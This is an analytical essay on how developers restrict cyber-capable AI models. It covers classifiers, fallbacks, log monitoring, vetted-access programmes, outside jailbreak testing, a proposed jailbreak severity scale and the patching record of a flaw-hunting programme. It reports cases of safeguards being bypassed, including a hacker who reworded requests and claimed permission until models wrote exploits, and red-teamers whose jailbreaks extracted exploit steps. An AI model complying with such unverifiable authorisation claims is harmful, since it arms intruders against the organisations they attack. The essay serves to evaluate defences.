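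Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyberattack capability, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but added extra safeguards to the public version because the model had done so well in tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic kept the same rating but thought the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

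That same day OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company had concluded Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. During testing the model found two zero-days and combined them.

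Astra may well be better at hacking, since it completed the AISI network that Mythos 5 could not. But the ratings come from different scales, and each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them. A rating is also a poor guide to how strict a gate will be, since Anthropic's lower tier came with the strongest safeguards the company had ever put on a model.

### Refusals and classifiers

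The first of these safeguards is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Its main weakness in cybersecurity is that the model cannot check whether a user has permission, which is often the only difference between legitimate security work and a crime. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models.

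For the most serious risks, Anthropic relies on separate classifiers, its strongest protections, rather than on the model's refusals. In June 2026 an AI researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the demonstration had only got the model to keep answering despite its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. It said that overcoming the refusals did not disable the classifiers. The distinction is fair, but in drawing it Anthropic in effect admits that refusals alone are weak.

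Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the classifiers account for most of the difference between what the public and the vetted partners can do. The classifiers work in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. If the probe flags an exchange, a second language model examines it, and the combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked.

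The first stage mainly saves money. The probe reuses calculations that the main model has already made, whereas running a second large model on every message would be expensive. When Anthropic introduced this design, it estimated that it would add about 1% to computing costs. The second model reads both sides of the conversation, which makes it better at recognising jailbreaks than an earlier version that read only the answers.

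Anthropic trained the hacking classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and on attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

The safeguards do not always flag an attempt at the first message. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A model can read a lot of code in 27 turns but would rarely finish a browser exploit, so this delay is probably tolerable for the hardest work and more of a concern for simple tasks.

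### What the classifiers block

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories, which it published in the summer of 2026. The table shows how it intended Fable 5 to treat each category at the time.

| Category | Examples | Treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
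| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems for authorised tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until better controls on users exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

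Anthropic drew the lines according to whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Defenders sometimes use the methods in the prohibited category. For example, they routinely hide test programs from their own security software to see whether it would notice a real intruder. Anthropic blocks this anyway because attackers gain far more from it. Legitimate uses are much more common in the high-risk category, and the company says they differ from crime in who does the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine either, so it blocks them all.

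The treatment of vulnerability finding was unusual because it depended on uplift. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models could also find, so that someone could fix them, but it wanted to keep attackers from using the model to find flaws that no other model could. This makes sense in principle, but it must be very difficult to apply, because when someone asks a model to search a program, nobody knows whether the program contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none.

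Since September, Fable 5.1 has allowed anyone to search source code for flaws, but its classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software. Defenders normally have the source code for their own products, which attackers often lack.

Everyone has the source code of open-source software, so the gate there depends on blocking the exploit. Anthropic seems to have accepted that finding flaws is no longer the scarce skill. When it tested its models on searching open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 caused a crash or worse in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took complete control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

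### The safety margin

No classifier can separate these categories perfectly, so Anthropic has its classifiers block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Widening the margin lets fewer attacks through but frustrates more honest users.

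The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who pushes slightly past the boundary will usually get help with something in the margin, such as finding an easy flaw, rather than with a working attack. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Later in June it trained another classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. The new classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging.

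Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests, or 1,000, are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

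The classifier blocks 50,940 requests, of which only about one in 51 is malicious. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to about one in 11, with no change in the number of malicious requests caught. Reducing false alarms would therefore help honest users much more than raising the detection rate.

The ten malicious requests that get through may also matter more than they seem to, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a wording that works can use it again, and a host that notices repeated attempts can close the account. Even so, the detection rate for single requests is weak evidence of how well a gate holds against a persistent attacker.

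### Falling back to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, and the user receives a notice. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model when Fable 5 came out, and it has its own, looser safeguards. Anthropic reported at launch that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those flagged for biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model. The rate is likely to be far higher for security professionals.

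The fallback makes mistakes less harmful to honest users, since an answer from Opus 4.8 is usually better than none, but it also gives attackers whatever help Opus 4.8 will provide. Anthropic's tests with Firefox give some idea of how much capability an attacker loses. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often. Both figures would be lower against a complete browser, because the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without its outer sandbox.

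In September Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for flagged requests to Fable 5.1, even though it had already released Opus 5. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts on the same test, so using it as the fallback would have given users much of the capability the classifiers were meant to block. Customers can still use Opus 5 directly, with that model's own safeguards.

### Watching for patterns

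An attacker can spread an operation over many conversations and accounts, but a classifier evaluates only one conversation. Developers therefore also search their logs for signs of abuse. The example above suggests that a single flag is weak evidence against a customer, so investigators have to look for patterns.

Because this requires records, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' services. The company says it logs every time a person views the data, doesn't use the data for training and almost always deletes it after 30 days. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks warned in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* that organisations in regulated industries would need to check whether the retention policy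 fits their legal obligations.

OpenAI faces the same conflict with customers who want "zero data retention", which means it keeps no record of their requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that it might restrict this option for its more permissive hacking models, especially for customers who reached them through another company, because it would know less about who those customers were and what they were doing.

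The best-known success of monitoring predates these models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers had got past the model's refusal training. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

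By then the group had broken into a few of its targets, so monitoring limited the damage rather than preventing it. The case can't show how often monitoring works, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns have gone undetected.

### Whom Anthropic admits

All these layers are designed for users the developer doesn't know. With vetted access, the developer finds out who the users are and then removes some of the safeguards.

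Anthropic chooses its partners in Project Glasswing largely by how much harm an attack on them could do. The project began in April with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Many of the new partners maintain software that numerous other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

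Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Partners' security matters because they use the model without the classifiers that protect the public version, so someone who stole an employee's login might be able to do the same. Anthropic consulted the US government about expanding the programme but ordinarily selected the partners itself.

The programme is small compared with the need Anthropic describes. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually require the most advanced hacking tools. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gives approved users fewer restrictions on the less capable Opus models, and as of September it planned to add Mythos 5.1 soon.

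Anthropic also gives all its large business customers some of the benefit of Mythos 5.1 without direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan their code and suggest patches for a person to review. Customers can't tell the model to attack something, so the product suits a company that wants to fix its own software but is less useful to a consultant who needs to test whether an intruder could get from one machine to another.

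### Whom OpenAI admits

OpenAI took a different approach, introducing Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. Those in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, the kind of analysis that Anthropic blocks for the public.

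OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria that it could apply automatically. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

Anthropic's approach favours organisations that are already large or important, so a small hospital has little chance of joining Glasswing. OpenAI's is more open, but an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, and a criminal may pass it with a clean record or a stolen passport. Verification still has some value against such people, because they risk losing their access and investigators have a record to start from.

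As its models became more capable, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach. When it announced Astra's Critical rating in September, it said only a small group of testers would get the model's strongest hacking tools. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards that might mistakenly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Fried reported that users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be asked to review a flagged action, but that a flagged task would stop if it came from a customer's software connected directly to the model.

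By the end of November, OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. Adults can apply individually for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models for work such as checking code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open to approved businesses and, in a few cases, individuals. Blue members get no special treatment on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. GPT-6 Cyber, its latest specialised hacking model, requires separate approval even for organisations in the Red tier and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

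OpenAI reviews each application and says that no purchase or contract guarantees acceptance. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor resembles Glasswing's test of importance more than the objective criteria OpenAI proposed in April. Approved customers must switch on the extra access, which is off by default. They may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass it on to their own customers.

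Government institutes test the public safeguards, but in both programmes the company decides which applicants to trust. An applicant rejected by OpenAI can try Anthropic, or vice versa, so an attacker needs to deceive only one of them.

### How well the safeguards resist attack

The most detailed evidence is about Fable 5. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because an attack takes many different steps, and needing a new jailbreak for each one slows the attacker down. The table shows the main outside tests before its June launch.

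| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Several days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
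| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some steps of longer attacks |

The bounty results are the most quoted evidence and probably the weakest. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker could do both. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and added that the private competition was short and had strict entry requirements.

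AISI's result is more troubling, even though it found no universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, its testers had a method that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still improving the method when Fable 5 came out. AISI warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time spent, because its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

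Trajectory Labs, a testing company, took five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the final safeguards, and then used it to exploit a Firefox flaw. This fits Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a fairly modest aim, since an intelligence service or a criminal group expecting a large ransom can easily spend that long on a jailbreak. Anthropic plans to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can notice and fix them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

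Fable 5's safeguards are clearly better than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could send the target model up to 400 messages and backtrack whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8, and only 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple and some had legitimate uses, so the tasks completed with Fable 5 are not necessarily a serious danger.

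### Since the launch

Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested the original and updated safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

In September, Anthropic changed its wording and said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. It defines a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that took an expert team months to develop might not qualify. The September statement is therefore weaker than the one in June, and could be true even if AISI or someone else had found a universal jailbreak and reported it privately.

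In an encouraging test of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions the testers did get an exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. If Anthropic is wrong, these sessions reveal a problem that no single developer can solve, because a developer's classifiers can't detect what a customer does with another company's model.

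Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used an automated attacker to ask Fable 5.1 for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects. It got something useful on two of the dual-use subjects and nothing useful on the other 198 subjects. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything an attacker could use.

Anthropic itself published nearly all these results, including those from outsiders, and it hired several of the testers. But it included unflattering findings and quoted AISI's statement at length. OpenAI's customers had less information when Astra's limits became public. OpenAI said it had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity.

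OpenAI also had to explain an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Fried, the incident occurred while OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for a test. Based on later tests, the company believes those safeguards would have prevented it. This may be true, but safeguards for customer use don't address the risks that arise when the developer uses its own model without them.

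Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible harmful prompt. Anthropic has said much the same about its own models. Vassilev's proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, and a gate that takes every attacker a month of expert work to get past would still be very useful. Maor described such safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades", since the ability remains in the model. He doubted that they would stop attackers with enough time, money and motivation.

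### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

If jailbreaks are inevitable, developers and governments need to agree on which ones are emergencies. Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

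An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points and adds up the results:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further assessment. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

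Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected popular logging software. If a jailbreak had let a model find this flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something extremely valuable, and the jailbreak would have received a severe rating. A jailbreak that let a model do exactly the same thing today would receive a rating of CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain no capability.

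This is a sensible way to measure uplift, and it means that ratings should fall as freely available models improve, even if the gates get no better. Once the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack AISI's test networks about as well as Mythos 5, a jailbreak that unlocked only that ability in Fable 5 offered attackers much less than it would have in June.

The scale is also open to dispute, because someone must decide which tools count as already available, and a developer has an interest in counting more of them. A technique that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, which is reasonable only while it stays secret.

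Resilient Cyber also criticizes the jailbreak scale by drawing on the history of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The US government stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap. A jailbroken chatbot that answers customers' questions is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical.

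The other criticism is that AI companies shouldn't own the scale that rates failures in their products. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body own it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The essay's author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so is not neutral. But Anthropic is also a member of that project, and merging the two efforts would at least mean that the company whose gate had failed was not the only one judging how badly.

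## Do the gates help defenders more than attackers?

The gates have probably helped defenders more than attackers so far, though by less than the best-known figures suggest. Project Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks, and large companies that maintain their own software seem to have fixed many of them. But by November, open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had patched only about one in eight of the suspected flaws Anthropic reported to them. A few months in which attackers have no equally good model are useful, but too short for open-source projects to fix most of what the models find. In July, the safeguards also obstructed a company investigating a break-in.

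### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models go on general sale or reach malicious actors. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. For the head start to do any good, four things have to be true:

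- attackers don't already have equally good tools
- defenders get the tools first
- defenders fix the flaws, and users install the fixes, before the lead ends
- the defenders whom the gate shuts out lose less than the attackers do

The number of flaws that Glasswing partners found with Mythos Preview is good evidence that the model is useful for defence, but weak evidence that keeping other people out helped. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale in April, Apple and Microsoft could still have searched their code with it, and so could thousands of organisations that Anthropic didn't invite. The benefit of the gate is the harm that attackers would have done with the model in the meantime, minus the harm from flaws that excluded defenders could have fixed and didn't, and nobody can observe either quantity directly.

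### Did attackers lack equal tools?

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals was already "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS obtained the hacker's working files.

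He was not an expert, and his instructions were often vague. Claude filled in the rest by looking for weaknesses, writing exploit code and collecting the data. He described the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording, stressed that he had permission, and the model complied. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine, and that governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

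This is strong evidence that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview. Uren accepted that open-weight models could not yet run a fully automated campaign, and that Kimi 2.5, the one whose test results he cited, was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. A month after he wrote, Kimi K3 produced no complete browser exploit in the British and American tests. So the debate was not moot in June, at least for difficult exploits. It came much closer to being moot in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at attacking test networks. Glasswing's first partners had about a seven-month head start on that skill.

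The hacker used hosted models from two American companies even though free alternatives existed, presumably because the hosted models were better or more convenient. If many criminals choose their tools the same way, a gate that works can slow them down even when a determined person could get around it.

Jaya Baloo, an executive at AISLE, the firm that tested small models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased, opposes restricting access. When asked for the best argument for restrictions in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she gave much the same one. On this argument, intelligence services already have the skills, so the worry is that many more people will acquire them. Access controls could slow that spread and raise attackers' costs.

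### Choosing which defenders go first

Security researchers call the strategy behind programmes like Glasswing "differential access". The developer influences who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It can restrict access, but it can also persuade or pay important defenders to use tools they would otherwise ignore.

| Level | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
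|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Anyone, with early access or funding for important defenders | Attackers can use them too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Users who pass checks and accept monitoring | Hard to administer, and slows adoption |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give an advantage normally limited to states | A few carefully vetted defenders | Most defenders get little direct benefit |

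The developer also has to consider how many other people depend on a defender and how safely that defender could use a powerful model. These two tests can conflict. A small water company may be critical to a whole town but have nobody who could run the model properly or protect the login. In that case, it makes more sense to give the model to a security provider that can do the work for the company.

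Anthropic started with nearly deny by default in April and has since used all three levels at once. Glasswing remained selective, the Cyber Verification Program managed access to weaker models, and since October any open-source project has been able to ask Anthropic for a scan. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic also combined Glasswing and the verification programme into three access tiers.

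Under differential access, developers should loosen a restriction as open-weight models catch up. Once an open-weight model matches a capability, attackers can get it by paying only to run the model, so the developer might as well promote the capability among defenders. The case for denying access to Mythos 5's network skills was therefore much stronger in June than in December. It may still hold for exploit writing, if open-weight models remain further behind in that area.

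### What Glasswing found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, with most partners finding hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

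Outsiders can't check most of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, since the industry conventionally keeps a flaw secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, and publishing earlier would help attackers. But this secrecy means we know least about the partners' own software, where the head start probably did the most good.

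We know more about open-source software because Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes running totals. Its models list suspected flaws, then one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends maintainers some findings without an independent check, for instance when they ask for everything at once.

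On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 suspected flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). A post archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, gives the totals from 22 May, so readers can see how far the repairs had progressed.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
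| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and the backlog nearly tripled. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported before 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The flaws without a known patch may not all have been dangerous. Anthropic had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before sending them, maintainers consider some real flaws not worth fixing, and Anthropic may have missed patches released without an announcement.

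*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes, up just 15 since September, and calls this a "staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, found that 217 was the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas 629 included every patch maintainers had released, whether or not they had replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of whether someone repaired the software. Neither number includes repairs that partners made privately to their own products.

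### Why the repairs are slow

By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it doesn't show how long the other 455 would take. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 flaws of that severity that it hadn't yet reported, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

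The quality of the reports is part of the problem, because maintainers need time even to reject a report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, Stenberg rejected 19 because they did not describe a vulnerability. Six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting a decision.

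These results are hard to reconcile with a true-positive rate of 94.2%. But KIberblick points out that the rate covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates as valid. Curl is also unusually well tested, so a higher proportion of false alarms is expected there. Projects that have had less attention may find the reports more useful.

KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick credits the fix rate to checking every finding and sending a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. The sample is small and KIberblick chose the projects, but the result suggests that maintainers respond to good reports. If so, the main shortage is of people to check findings. Keeping a model away from attackers gives defenders more time but doesn't otherwise help with that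 shortage.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, businesses used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own software without having to go through volunteers. The comparison slightly weakens the case for gates, though, because the product ran on Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

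### How much can defenders fix in a few months?

To illustrate what a lead is worth, suppose that defenders know about a fixed set of flaws when the lead begins and fix half of the remaining ones every three months. The share still open after *t* months is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/3, which is about 40% after four months and about 20% after seven.

Three months is a realistic figure for well-known flaws. Poireault reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) that the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit was 87 days. But organisations fix most flaws more slowly. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* uses older data from over 500 firms and finds that an average organisation takes 159 days to fix half of its vulnerabilities. The table shows the effect of this slower rate, and of a two-month wait before repairs begin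 while someone finds, checks and reports the flaws.

| Assumption | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half fixed every three months | 40% | 20% |
| Half fixed every 159 days | 59% | 40% |
| Two months' wait, then half fixed every three months | 63% | 31% |

Even a short lead is worth having, though critics of gates often dismiss it because it lasts only a few months. In the first row, defenders fix about 21% of the flaws in the first month, more than in any later month. Extending the lead from four months to seven would halve the number of flaws still open when it ends. If finding and reporting the flaws takes up the first two months, as in the last row, defenders fix none of them during a two-month lead, and a four-month lead leaves nearly two-thirds open.

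Open-source repairs seem to be slower than any row in the table, since about 60% or more of Anthropic's early reports had no known patch after five months. A patch protects only the people who install it, so the share of vulnerable machines will be even higher.

The assumption of steady halving also underestimates how many old flaws remain open. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) describes data on 1,293 firms in which between 86% and 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. If flaws arrived at a steady rate and firms fixed half of them every three months, only about half of the open ones would be that old. Firms fix some flaws quickly and never fix others, and a longer lead won't help much with the ones they never fix.

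On the other hand, defenders don't need to fix every flaw. Using Microsoft's data, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) report in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attackers concentrate on a small proportion of published flaws. A defender who repairs the right fifth may remove most of the danger, so choosing well could matter more than having an extra month.

Every public patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Pogorelec (2026) cites figures from the security firm Rapid7 showing that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, while the median time to patch is 87 days. Glasswing therefore creates some risk by getting flaws fixed, because attackers may not have known about them before.

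After a patch is released, attackers still have to turn it into an attack, so a gate on exploit writing is useful even if they can find flaws without the gated model. How useful it is depends on the flaw. Calif wrote its FreeBSD exploit in less than a day with a model already on sale, so a gate on Mythos Preview would not have prevented that exploit. The gate may have protected people from exploits that only Mythos Preview could write.

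So far attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities that it attributed to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. It concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But the number would also be low if patches arrived in time and attackers lacked the tools to use the flaws, so it is weak evidence either way.

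### The case for opening the models to everyone

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks restricting access is a mistake even for the strongest closed models. He wants companies to make the models' cyber capabilities widely available, watch for abuse and respond quickly when they find it (Saxe 2026, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*).

His argument starts from defenders' advantages. They far outnumber attackers, have much more computing power, and control the software, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. They may also have more to gain from AI. A skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods, whereas defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt something new.

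Attackers can take an open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. Saxe thinks they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where a dedicated team may notice and block them. If that is right, the gates on closed models mostly affect honest users.

The evidence since April supports parts of this. Defenders don't need a frontier model to fix most of the weaknesses Saxe wants fixed, such as administration pages open to the internet, accounts with excessive permissions and logins that require only a password. Threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft suggested to him that AI had mostly improved existing methods of attack, especially research on targets and deceptive messages. There had been no sudden crisis. But the strongest models had been behind gates for most of that time, so we can't infer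 what would have happened without the gates.

His claim about closed models looks weaker. The hacker in Uren's example relied on two of them for over 1,000 sessions, and the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to break into several organisations before anyone stopped it. These attackers were willing to work under monitoring, and it didn't catch them soon enough to protect their first victims. Better monitoring might, which is a reason to improve it before giving everyone access to the most dangerous capabilities.

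I also doubt that equal access would help both sides equally in the short run.

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, check it, write a patch and get people to install it. Glasswing's open-source results show how long this takes even when the defender starts first. Saxe's argument is much stronger for companies that can find and fix flaws in their own code before release, because attackers never see those flaws.

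### Small firms, maintainers and independent researchers

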